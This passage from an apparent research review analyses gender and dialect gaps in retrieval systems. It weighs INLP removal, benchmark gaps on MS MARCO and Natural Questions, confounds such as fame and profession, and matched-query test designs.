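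INLP might also remove too little, because it deletes only the information a linear classifier can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They also warn that gender can become undetectable across a whole dataset but remain detectable within one part of it, such as biographies of nurses. This matters for retrieval because, given a query about the first female prime minister, the retriever mostly has to distinguish passages about prime ministers from each other. The five-point loss could therefore understate how much the gendered queries depend on gender information.

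### Why the control can't correct the gap

A normal neutral score might seem to show that a female–male gap is about gender and not about difficulty. It doesn't. If $F$, $M$ and $N$ are the average scores on female, male and neutral queries, then measuring both gendered groups against the neutral one gives

$$(F-N)-(M-N)=F-M$$

The neutral average cancels out of the gap between female and male queries, whatever its value. If the female queries happen to be about more obscure people, the gap includes that difference in difficulty, and the neutral queries cannot reveal or remove it. For the same reason, the five-point loss does not show whether female queries do worse than male ones, and the gap remained after gender was removed.

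Neutral queries can also differ from gendered ones in ways unrelated to gender, such as being shorter, less specific or about other topics. "Who was the first prime minister of Finland" has one fewer condition than the female version, so more passages are likely to fit it. Before the removal, the retrievers scored about 19 to 22 points on neutral queries and 15 to 19 on gendered ones, which suggests that the gendered queries were already harder. A difference in differences subtracts this initial difference. However, if the right passage for a harder query scores only slightly above other passages, any loss of detail would lower scores more on harder queries, and the difference in differences would not correct for that.

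### Neutral wording and male answers

A neutral query is worded without reference to gender, but its answer can still be a man or a woman. Many neutral queries probably have a man as the answer, such as "Who was Finland's first prime minister?"

About 76% of the questions about people in Natural Questions involve a man and 27% a woman, with some involving both, according to Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*. Yet 59% of the gendered queries in NQ-gender are female. Let $a_F$ be the share of questions about women that get a female label in NQ-gender, and $a_M$ the share of questions about men that get a male one. To produce the observed split,

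$$\frac{a_F}{a_M}=\frac{59/41}{27/76}\approx 4$$

A question about a woman would be about four times as likely as a question about a man to mention gender in a way that gets it labeled. This is probably because searchers often treat men as the default and don't mention their gender.

This is an inference from two sets of counts that aren't fully comparable. Gor and colleagues included people mentioned anywhere in the question, the answer or the title of the source page, while NQ-gender covers only questions with words like "who". The 59% may also apply only to queries with a gender constraint. English also contributes to the imbalance, since "actress" always marks a woman but "actor" can refer to anyone. The factor of four is therefore rough, although these problems would have to be large to reverse its direction.

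Studies of other text have similar findings. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) found that the concept of a person "prioritizes men over women" in a collection of over 630 billion English words. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports that "first woman" is one of the phrases most strongly associated with women in Wikipedia biographies.

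### When searchers spell out gender

Search logs give more direct evidence of when people type a gendered word. *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation* (Raj, Craswell and colleagues, 2023) examined roughly 4.7 million Bing searches from 2021 in which someone repeated a query with a gendered term added. The added term was for women in 54% of these searches and for men in 46%. If men were always the default, nearly all the additions should have been for women.

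The balance depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic of the first query | Share of additions that were for women |
|---|---|
| History | 82% |
| Politics | 70% |
| Sports and outdoors | 62% |
| Shopping and fashion | 50% |
| Parenting | 41% |

This fits a linguistic theory called markedness, which holds that people mention a characteristic when it differs from what a listener would assume. Listeners assume that a person discussed in history or politics is a man, and perhaps that a person discussed in parenting is a woman. Natural Questions has many questions about officeholders and athletes, so a male default is plausible there.

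However, Raj and colleagues found that markedness doesn't explain the whole pattern. They used word vectors to estimate how male or female each original query was. If people mainly added gender to depart from a default, they should have added "men" to queries that leaned female and "women" to queries that leaned male. The overall correlation went that way but was weak, and for every topic it stayed between -0.2 and 0.2. People also added the gender that a query already suggested, as with "baby doll dress". They may have wanted to filter out the few results that didn't suit them. About 13% of the additions came from people clicking a query that Bing had recommended, so the logs partly reflect Bing's design.

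Adding the word usually helped. People clicked on results 2.6 times as often afterward, and in 62% of cases the result they clicked had been missing from the first page. Some of that increase may come from people who rewrote the query before reading the first results properly, since the median time between the two queries was only 19 seconds.

A query can be worded neutrally even when the searcher wants results about one gender. Someone who types "NCAA basketball score" and then "NCAA women's basketball score" probably wanted the women's result the first time. A benchmark would label the first query neutral, and if its annotators marked a passage about the men's game as relevant, a retriever that favors men's results would get a perfect score on that query. A retriever can therefore score normally on neutral queries even if it has learned the same male default that many searchers have.

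### Splitting neutral queries by the answer's gender

The average over neutral queries could also hide two opposite changes. Suppose a retriever associates "prime minister" with men. On neutral queries, this would help it find male answers and hinder it in finding female ones. Removing gender would then lower scores for neutral queries with male answers and raise them for those with female answers. If three quarters of the answers are men, a fall of one point for them and a rise of three points for women would leave the average unchanged:

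$$0.75\times(-1)+0.25\times 3=0$$

So "unaffected" may mean that gender played no part in neutral queries, or that it played two parts that cancelled out.

Researchers could find out by splitting the neutral queries by the gender of their answers and calculating the change in each group. Gor and colleagues have shown that this labelling is practical. They used a program to link people in the questions to Wikidata, which recorded a gender for more than 99% of them. They looked for a person first in the answer, then in the question, and then in the title of the source page. Under that order, a question that names a man and has his wife as the answer would count as female.

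The number of questions limits what the test can detect. Gor and colleagues counted 610 questions about men and 196 about women in the part of Natural Questions they tested, and some of those contain gendered words. With groups that size and the same standard deviation of 0.27, the two changes would have to differ by more than about four points to be distinguishable from chance. The cancelling changes in the example differ by exactly four, so the test could easily miss them.

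The much larger training portion of Natural Questions would solve this. It would normally be unsuitable because many retrievers have been trained on its questions and answers, but the MultiContrievers were trained only on pairs from the same document. Gor and colleagues count about 34,000 questions involving people in the training portion, of which roughly 9,000 involve women. Even if only a third of these were neutral in wording, a difference of about one point would be detectable.

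The same split would give a female–male gap on neutral queries, which contain no gendered words. That gap would need more careful interpretation than the before-and-after changes, because a raw difference between the two halves could come from the people's professions. Gor and colleagues found that the women in Natural Questions are disproportionately entertainers, with too few scientists to draw firm conclusions about them.

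## Reported gaps, and why two benchmarks point in opposite directions

On MS MARCO, retrievers rank passages worse for female queries than for male ones. On Natural Questions, a question-answering system gives more correct answers about women than about men. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the systems had different tasks and the researchers defined "female query" differently.

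### Lower scores for female queries on MS MARCO

Seyedsalehi and colleagues ran three systems on 1,405 female and 1,405 male MS MARCO queries, using labels from the classifier trained on crowd workers' judgements. Two of the systems are dense retrievers built with Sentence-BERT, a common method for turning a language model into an encoder of whole texts. One starts from a compact model called MiniLM and the other from the even smaller BERT-tiny. The third system is BM25. The table gives their MRR@10 scores, with the gap expressed in three ways:

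| System | Male | Female | Gap | Gap as a share of the female score | Extra shortfall from a perfect score on female queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.4913 | 0.4292 | −0.062 | 14.5% | 12% |
| BERT-tiny | 0.4065 | 0.3397 | −0.067 | 19.7% | 11% |
| BM25 | 0.2783 | 0.2284 | −0.050 | 21.8% | 7% |

Each of the three systems is the worst by one measure. BERT-tiny has the largest absolute gap, BM25 has the largest relative gap, and MiniLM has the largest shortfall on female queries relative to its shortfall on male ones. But there is little point in ranking them, because their gaps differ by at most 0.017, between BERT-tiny and BM25. Two gaps would have to differ by about 0.02 to be distinguishable from chance, if Sakai's estimate of how much two systems' scores differ on the same query carries over to reciprocal rank.

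The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger. With groups of this size, a gap of about 0.03 can be distinguished from chance, and all three gaps are well above that. A gap of 0.062 would arise if the judged passage fell from first place to second for one in eight female queries, or from first place to outside the top ten for one in sixteen. Seyedsalehi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a weaker match between female queries and their judged passages, and they narrowed it by balancing the training data.

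Seyedsalehi, one of the same researchers, reports a newer measurement on the same query sets in a doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems* (2025). A model that reads the query and passage together had an MRR@10 of 0.3939 for male queries and 0.3178 for female ones, a gap of −0.076. The thesis gives standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.34, a little below the 0.4 assumed so far. With these, the standard error of the gap is 0.013, so the gap is almost six standard errors from zero.

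The thesis describes the gap as 19%, which isn't comparable to BERT-tiny's 20% because Seyedsalehi divided by the male score this time. Dividing by the female score, as in the 2022 study, gives 24%.

Seyedsalehi also trained a version of the model that splits its internal vector into a gender part and a content part, and ranks passages using only the content part. Scores rose for both groups, to 0.4093 and 0.3511, and the gap shrank by 0.018 to −0.058. This is encouraging, but the change in the gap could still be due to chance.

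All four gaps depend on the same queries, automatic labels and sparse relevance judgements, so they are not four independent findings.

### An unstated gap on NQ-gender

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found a gap between female and male queries on NQ-gender, but the text of their paper doesn't give its size or direction. Female queries presumably score lower, since the suggested explanations, poorer articles about women or harder queries, make sense only in that case.

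One retriever's gender gap would have to be roughly four to seven points of nDCG@10 to stand out from chance. That is at least about a quarter of the average score, since the retrievers averaged about 15 to 19 points on gendered queries. The threshold depends on the standard deviation of the scores and on whether the published 59/41 split covers all 816 queries. When scores between 0 and 1 average 0.17, their standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.17\times 0.83}\approx 0.38$, and it is probably nearer 0.3. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues have released their code and results, so anyone could check whether the gap is large enough.

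For now, NQ-gender provides weak support for the MS MARCO result. Its gap is probably in the same direction, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the gap is substantial or could be due to chance in a sample of a few hundred queries.

### Higher accuracy for women on Natural Questions

Gor and colleagues tested one strong system on each of four question-answering datasets. The shares below are for the test questions about people. They can add up to more than 100% because some questions involve both a man and a woman.

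| Dataset | Involve a man | Involve a woman | Does the system have to search? | Significant link between gender and accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 28% | No | Yes |
| SQuAD | 95% | 5% | No | No |
| Quizbowl | 92% | 10% | Yes | No |
| TriviaQA | 83% | 20% | Yes | No |

Quizbowl consists of questions from academic quiz competitions. Natural Questions has the highest share of women, which Gor and colleagues attribute to its many questions about entertainment. SQuAD has only about 60 questions about women, so we can conclude almost nothing about gender from its result.

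The results for Natural Questions were:

| People involved | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 161 | 196 | 82.1% |
| Men only | 433 | 610 | 71.0% |
| Both | 9 | 38 | 23.7% |

Gor and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which checks whether accuracy is independent of the category, and got a p-value of about $2\times 10^{-12}$. The p-value is this small mostly because of the 38 questions involving both genders. Repeating the test on women and men alone gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still significant.

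Counting the mixed questions towards both groups also reduces the advantage for women from 11 points to 4, with accuracy at 72.6% for women and 68.2% for men. These questions are hard for reasons that may be unrelated to gender. One asks who says the line "that which we call a rose", and the dataset accepts both Juliet and William Shakespeare. Gor and colleagues note that questions in Natural Questions with several accepted answers are often ambiguous.

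To find out what was behind the difference, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question changes the chance of a right answer:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_j\right)}$$

Each $x_j$ is a feature, such as the person's gender, their profession, or whether the question starts with "who". Raising a feature by one multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{\beta_j}$. Starting with "who" roughly doubled the odds ($\beta=0.773$), and each doubling in the number of accepted answers cut the odds by 85% ($\beta=-1.893$). Questions about people in science or technology had about half the odds ($\beta=-0.715$), though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. With these features in the model, neither being male nor being female had a significant effect.

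Gor and colleagues were surprised by this and warn readers not to make too much of it, since "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". They are cautious mainly because the datasets contain too few women, and too few kinds of women. Their method also makes it hard to tell how large a gender effect the data might still allow. Before testing for significance, they used LASSO to drop features with little apparent effect, and they report no estimates for features left off the final list. Even the simple difference between the 196 questions about women and the 610 about men has a margin of error of more than six points, so a real disadvantage for women of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

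### Reading a page and finding one

The system that Gor and colleagues tested on Natural Questions received the Wikipedia page that Google had already found and only had to pick out the answer, whereas the MS MARCO retrievers had to find one passage among 8.8 million. A passage about Anneli Jäätteenmäki could be hard to find but easy to extract an answer from, which would lower the female score on a retrieval test and raise it on a reading test.

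If a system has to do both, its chance of a right answer is roughly the chance of finding the page times the chance of reading it correctly:

$$P(\text{right answer})\approx P(\text{found})\times P(\text{read correctly}\mid\text{found})$$

Suppose a retriever finds the page for 60% of questions about women and 70% of questions about men, and the reading system has the accuracies that Gor and colleagues measured. The overall accuracy is then $0.60\times 0.82=0.49$ for women and $0.70\times 0.71=0.50$ for men. These are almost equal, even though the retriever does better on questions about men and the reading system does better on questions about women.

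This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the systems for TriviaQA and Quizbowl did have to search, and gender made no significant difference there either. TriviaQA is the more informative of the two because its test questions include about 750 that involve only women and 3,650 that involve only men, enough to detect a difference of roughly five points in accuracy. Its result makes it less likely that searching for information about women is always harder, but it doesn't contradict the MS MARCO result, since a point of accuracy isn't the same as a point of MRR.

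### The person's gender and the query's wording

Gor and colleagues classified questions by the person's gender in Wikidata, so "What did Clara Barton found?" counts as a question about a woman. NQ-gender would exclude that question because it contains neither "who" nor a gendered word. MS MARCO's female group also includes medical questions that aren't about any particular person.

These groups may have few questions in common, and they test different abilities. For the Clara Barton question, a retriever mostly has to match a name, a kind of rare word that even BM25 handles well. To find the first female prime minister of Finland, it has to use the word "female" to choose among several prime ministers. A retriever could easily be good at the first task and bad at the second.

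An experiment with language models shows how much wording can matter. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked six models who won the medals in 338 Olympic team events, half of them women's events and half the matching men's events. When the question stated the gender, each model was about equally accurate for women's and men's events. The differences in F1 score ranged from 0.05 in favour of women to 0.01 in favour of men, and none was significant.

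When Biester removed the gender from the question, the models tended to give the men's results. When GPT-4o's answers didn't mention which event they were about, the medallists they listed matched the men's results better than the women's by 0.28. The main exception was artistic gymnastics, where answers clearly leaned towards the women's results.

This test shows that the same events can produce no gender gap or a clear one, depending on a single word in the question. A benchmark that includes only questions with gendered words could therefore give a different result from one that includes every question about a woman. The models answered from memory, so the test didn't measure ranking quality.

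### Professions and Simpson's paradox

Profession could also matter, because the system did well on entertainers and badly on scientists, and entertainers are overrepresented among the women in Natural Questions. Gor and colleagues warn that an imbalance like this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when we compare them within each category, such as profession.

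For example, suppose a system answers 200 questions about women and 600 about men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainers | 153 of 180 (85%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Scientists | 10 of 20 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |
| All | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 435 of 600 (72.5%) |

The system scores five points lower on questions about women than on questions about men in each profession, but nine points higher on questions about women overall. This is because questions about entertainers are easy, and they make up 90% of the questions about women but only half of those about men. Weighting both professions equally gives averages of 67.5% for women and 72.5% for men, the same five-point gap as within each profession.

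The overall figures in this example are close to the real ones, but the mix of professions is not. Only about 5% of the questions about people in the Natural Questions test, roughly 40, were about science or technology. Even if all 40 were about men, and the system's accuracy on them was 17 points lower, they would reduce the average for men by only about one point, so scientists can't explain most of an 11-point difference. Other professions may contribute, as may features like the number of accepted answers. Gor and colleagues found that the advantage for women was no longer significant after they accounted for the other features, which is a weaker result than a reversal.

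The medical questions in MS MARCO's female group could have the opposite effect. If they made up 30% of the group and scored 0.2 lower than the rest, they would lower the female average by 0.06, which is nearly all of MiniLM's gap. Seyedsalehi and colleagues don't break down the scores by topic, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from these questions. Anyone with the query list could find out by removing them and recalculating the gap.

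### Tests on newer systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the female–male gap on a current embedding model (the encoder in a dense retriever). Seyedsalehi's thesis comes closest to a repeat, but it uses small models from the BERT era. The MultiContrievers and the systems tested by Gor and colleagues date from the same period, so all the gaps reported so far come from technology that is several years old.

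Researchers have instead moved to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer. Two RAG studies report how well the retriever found articles about women and men.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, used 48 subject areas from a Wikipedia search benchmark. For each one, they wrote 100 questions that named a relevant man and a relevant woman and asked which was relevant to the subject, so both were right. They then checked how high each person's article ranked in the top five. In one version of their system, the results for two sizes of the same retriever were:

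| Retriever | MRR@5, women's articles | MRR@5, men's articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.5426 | 0.4339 | +0.109 |
| E5-large | 0.2044 | 0.2418 | −0.037 |

The smaller model favoured women and the larger one, E5-large, favoured men. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up more bias, but I am cautious about that reading because E5-large also scored about half as well overall as the smaller model.

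 That is odd for a larger version of the same model, and it may point to a problem with the setup.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the articles affects the language model's answer. They gave the model both correct articles and changed only which came first. When the man's article came first, the share of answers naming only the man exceeded the share naming only the woman by 13 percentage points. When the woman's came first, the two shares were within one point of each other. Ranking can therefore affect the answer even when the model receives both articles.

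Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used similar questions but separated the results by topic. They measured recall@5, the share of cases in which a person's article reached the top five. On RoMQA, a dataset of questions with many right answers, women's articles did better on eight of nine topics, by 1.3 points on average. On the Wikipedia benchmark that Wu and colleagues used, women's articles did better on five topics and men's on four. The average difference was under a point, but differences on individual topics ranged from 11 points in favour of women on former countries to 7 in favour of men on sociology.

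The RoMQA results suggest that a retriever's gender gap is a poor predictor of the gap in the final answers. The language model named only the man more often than only the woman on four topics, and women's articles had higher recall on all four. The answers favoured women most on Southeast Asia, the only topic where men's articles had higher recall. The gaps in the answers were small, at most about four percentage points.

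Neither study repeats the MS MARCO or NQ-gender measure. Each question names both a man and a woman, so the queries can't be split into female and male groups, and the retriever can rely on the names. Park and colleagues also used a retriever from 2022, E5-base.

Two other recent papers use gender-neutral queries and are less closely related to this measure. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) uses 118 queries to compare the scores of male, female and neutral versions of the same document. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses questions about 55 occupations.

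*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) tests the original Contriever, but it scores the fairness of the language model's answers. On gender, where a lower score is fairer, adding Contriever raised the score of a small Llama model from 0.02 to 0.56 but lowered that of a larger Mistral model from 0.58 to 0.54. The retriever's effect seems to depend heavily on the model that uses its results.

Repeating the MS MARCO measurement on a current embedding model would take little work, because Seyedsalehi and colleagues have published their data and code. Interpreting the result would be harder, because many embedding models have trained on MS MARCO and missing judgements distort the scores of strong retrievers most. A useful repeat would therefore need new judgements of the top results for both groups.

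## Using matched queries to separate gender from difficulty

Since neutral queries can't separate the effect of gender from differences in difficulty, the cleanest approach would be to compare pairs of queries that are alike in everything except the group they signal. For pair $i$, the difference in score is

$$s(q_i^F)-s(q_i^M)=g+(h_i^F-h_i^M)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the effect of gender, $h_i^F$ and $h_i^M$ are how easy the two queries are for other reasons, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In a perfectly matched pair the bracket is zero, so the average difference over many pairs is an estimate of $g$.

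Such pairs are hard to make for gender. Changing "female" to "male" in the question about Finland's first female prime minister changes the answer from Anneli Jäätteenmäki to a man. This also changes the relevant passage and how much people have written about the person, and it removes the gender constraint.

Changing the answer can by itself affect the score. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) kept the query fixed and compared one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer they named. They also estimated how likely each answer was under the language model inside each retriever. The more likely one answer was relative to the other, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage naming it. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 across eight retrievers, with Contriever at 0.29. If a model's training data contains far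 more about the man than about Jäätteenmäki, his passage may have an advantage that would look like an effect of gender.

### A matched test with dialect

Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the dialect of a question while keeping its meaning the same. Their collection contained 112,165 responses written by doctors on HealthCareMagic, a website where patients ask about their health. The relevant document for each question is the response the patient originally received.

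They sampled 4,999 questions a classifier had labelled White Mainstream English (WME). They then produced three rewritings of each question by adding features of African American Language (AAL) with two existing methods, one for grammar and one for spelling that reflects pronunciation. For example, "Hi doctor, how can the renal function be monitored" became "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored".

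Both queries in a pair have the same relevant document. Someone asking how to monitor kidney function during dialysis, for example, needs the same response whichever dialect they use. The document's length, its wording and the other documents it is ranked against are the same for both queries, so none of them can explain a difference within a pair.

Their unpaired comparison used 647 real AAL questions and 659 real WME questions from different patients. In a third test, a language model translated the 647 AAL questions into WME. The first two columns give the WME score minus the AAL score in mean reciprocal rank, calculated over the whole ranking, and the last gives the change after translation:

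| Retriever | Gap, rewritten pairs | Gap, real questions | Change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | +0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | +0.023 |

All six retrievers ranked the right response lower for AAL questions in both comparisons. On average, the gaps were about 1.7 times as large on real questions as on the pairs, although BGE-large's was smaller. Tang and colleagues suggest that AAL speakers may be at a greater disadvantage in practice than the pairs indicate, because their questions also differ in content.

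Pairing also makes the estimates more precise. The margin of error is about 0.044 for BGE-large's gap on the real questions but about 0.017 for its result in the translation test, which pairs each of the 647 AAL questions with its own translation.

The rewritten questions are not always believable AAL. One patient's "Hi I have a problem with my gum" became "Hi She have a problem with for me gum". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably inflate the gaps. This is a serious concern for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI's model, because translation barely changed their scores, and the margins of error exclude an improvement as large as the gap on the rewritten pairs. For these three, garbled text may explain most of the gap on the rewritten pairs, and the content of the real questions may explain most of the gap on those. Translation can also lose medical details, which would hide some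 of its benefit. The evidence that dialect itself lowers rankings is therefore stronger for the other three retrievers.

Two further analyses examined whether vocabulary alone explains the gaps. In the first, the researchers scored each word by how much more one group used it than the other, and added up the scores in each query to get a total, $\text{lex}$. They then fitted

$$\Delta_i=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{lex}_i^{\text{WME}}-\text{lex}_i^{\text{AAL}})+\varepsilon_i$$

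where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in reciprocal rank within pair $i$, and $\alpha$ is the gap expected when the two totals are equal. The estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.021 to 0.047, close to the original gaps, and no retriever had a $\beta$ distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a simple vocabulary explanation, but it relies on extrapolation. The totals differed by 574 on average, with a standard deviation of 370, so few pairs can have been near zero.

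In the real questions, the words most typical of the AAL group included "she", "her", "periods" and "baby". The analysis therefore reflected what patients asked about as well as their dialect, a confusion that matched pairs prevent.

In the second analysis, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise dialect from the vectors of the four dense retrievers with public weights. The classifiers were almost perfect, with an F1 score of about 0.99, and most layers added information beyond the individual words. The researchers call this a prerequisite for a gap that goes beyond vocabulary, not proof of one. Errors in the rewriting may also have made the dialect easier to recognise.

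Tang and colleagues call the harm allocational because worse retrieval gives people unequal access to information, especially about health. Their argument is stronger than the equivalent one for NQ-gender because people who write in AAL get the worse rankings themselves, although rank is still only a rough measure of access.

### Why fame has to match

A gender test can't keep the answer fixed in the same way, so a researcher would have to match the people the queries are about. Fame is probably the most important thing to match. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tested 24 types of simple question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR, an early dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 49.7% of questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25. For birthplace questions, the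 figures were 25.4% and 75.3%. DPR did well on the most common entities but much worse on rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common they were.

Newer dense retrievers have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity:

| Retriever | Rarest entities | Most common entities |
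|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, a larger and newer dense retriever | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR, a version of Contriever with extra training on rare entities | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Differences this large could create a gender gap in a retriever that ignores gender. Suppose 60% of male queries are about common entities and 40% about rare ones, and the reverse is true of female queries. With Contriever's figures, the success rate would be 68.9% for male queries and 63.4% for female ones, a gap of 5.5 points. BM25 would do slightly better on the female queries.

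PopQA questions name the entity, whereas NQ-gender queries usually describe a person whose name is the answer, so these figures may not apply exactly to NQ-gender. But the preference for expected answers that Avigad and colleagues found would probably also favour famous people.

Fame is also hard to measure fairly. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a study of matching names to encyclopedia entries, found that page views, the obvious measure, understated the difficulty of entities with sparse Wikidata records and articles in few languages. Counting links to a person's Wikipedia article has a different problem. *First Women, Second Sex* found that men's articles are disproportionately central in the link network, so a woman with as many links as a man may be better known than he is. Matching on links could therefore hide part of a gender gap.

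Even with a perfect measure of fame, some entities would still be easier to retrieve than others. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often retrievers found Wikipedia entities in response to related queries. Some entities came up consistently and others were almost always missing, and the entities' vectors alone partly predicted which. A gender test would need many pairs to average out these individual differences.

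### Building a gender pair

Besides fame, a matched gender test should hold four things fixed:

- **Profession.** Gor and colleagues adjusted for it with a regression, but matching avoids having to assume how profession affects the score.
- **Article length.** A longer article gives the retriever more passages to find, and its passages may also be longer. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, report that dense retrievers prefer a short passage to a longer one with the same evidence.
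- **Wording.** The queries should differ only in the gendered word, and both should need it or neither should. The passages need similar wording too, since Goyal and colleagues found that retrievers favour passages that repeat a name or put the answer early.
- **Number of judged passages.** A difference here would affect nDCG@10.

*Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical way to find pairs of people. It pairs each woman's biography with the man's biography that has the most similar Wikipedia categories, giving more weight to rare categories such as "American short story writers" than to common ones such as "Living people". This produced 64,828 pairs. The women's articles averaged 669 words and the men's 792, although earlier studies, mostly without matching, had found women's articles longer. Matching may not be the only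 reason for the reversal, since the study also left out very short articles and people who had died.

Sport provides some of the best candidates for matched queries. Consider "who won the women's singles at Wimbledon in 2012" and the same question about the men's singles:

| | Women's singles | Men's singles | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Serena Williams | Roger Federer | No |
| Profession | Tennis player | Tennis player | Yes |
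| Gendered word needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fame | Very famous | Very famous | Roughly; page views would need checking |
| Main article on the event | Women's draw | Men's draw | No; lengths would need checking |
| Judged passages | Depends on the annotators | Depends on the annotators | Only if annotators judge both sets equally fully |

This is a much closer match than the Finnish pair, but the answer and the article still differ. A researcher could get closer to Tang and colleagues' design by using a passage that lists all of that year's champions, so that both queries have the same relevant document. Even then, the passage might name the men's champion first, which could favour the male query, and the collection might contain more misleading passages about one event than about the other.

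Results from many pairs should also be broken down by topic. When Park and colleagues averaged their gender gaps in generated answers over nine topics, gaps in opposite directions cancelled almost completely, leaving an average of −0.0004. The average size of the gaps, ignoring direction, was 0.0175, but chance alone would make this figure positive even if every true gap were zero.

### Changing the document instead of the query

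Another kind of matched test leaves the query alone and changes the gendered words in a document, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of gender signals inside retrievers. If $d_m$ and $d_f$ are the male and female versions, the result is

$$s(d_m,q)-s(d_f,q)$$

The match is very close because the two versions can be otherwise identical. But this difference measures a scoring preference rather than a gap between female and male queries, and either can exist without the other.

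Suppose, for the query about Finland's first female prime minister, the right passage scores 5.0 and the best wrong passage, about a man, scores 4.5. If a retriever adds 0.3 to every passage with male words, the order stays the same, but if it adds 0.6, the wrong passage ranks first. On a male query, the right passage would usually get the same bonus and keep its lead. How much a preference for male words affects the gender gap therefore depends on how close the competing passages' scores are. A gap can also arise without such a preference, for example because the women are less famous.

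The ideal result differs too. For a query such as "salary negotiation tips", swapping "he" for "she" in a passage shouldn't change its score, but for the query about the first female prime minister, the retriever should score the passage about a woman higher.

### Whether to adjust for coverage

Matching may remove part of the unfairness the test is meant to measure. Field and colleagues found that articles about women were shorter than those about comparable men and appeared in fewer languages, an average of 5.4 compared with 6.1. If editors have neglected women, a test that compares only articles of equal length leaves out one way searches for women go wrong. Tang and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their analysis, where differences in vocabulary may themselves reflect bias.

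The best reply is that adjusted and unadjusted gaps answer different questions. The unadjusted gap shows whether people who search for women get worse results. The adjusted gap shows whether the retriever ranks passages about women lower than equivalent passages about men. In this invented example, the brackets give the share of each group's queries:

| | Famous people | Obscure people | Average |
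|---|---|---|---|
| Male queries | 0.80 (60%) | 0.52 (40%) | 0.688 |
| Female queries | 0.78 (40%) | 0.50 (60%) | 0.612 |

The unadjusted gap is −0.076. Among equally famous people it is only −0.02, and the other −0.056 comes from more of the female queries being about obscure people. Both figures are needed because the unadjusted gap shows how much worse the results are for women overall, but on its own it would exaggerate the role of gender in the ranking.

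A developer can influence both the adjusted gap and the rest of the gap, so the rest should not be blamed on the collection alone. Zhang and colleagues used extra training to cut Contriever's disadvantage on rare entities from 28 points to 7. In the earlier example with 60% and 40% shares, this would shrink the gap from 5.5 points to 1.4 without any new articles about women.

Matching also narrows the range of queries that a test covers. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compared male and female users of Bing, keeping only searches with the same query, results page and final click. It found no gender difference in satisfaction, but the matching had reduced 16 million distinct queries to 19,000, most of them popular. A matched gender test would similarly lose women who have no close male counterpart. The first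 woman to hold an office often has none, so the test could exclude many of the queries in which the word "female" matters most.

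## Where the gap comes from

A gap between female and male queries could come from the retriever's vectors, the relevance judgements, the collection or the queries. Several of these could contribute at once, and the right fix depends on which matter most.

### Removing gender from the vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied INLP to the retriever's vectors, which deletes the directions that a linear classifier uses to recognise gender. Scores on female and male queries fell by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. They conclude that the gap comes from the collection, the queries or both, and not from the vectors.

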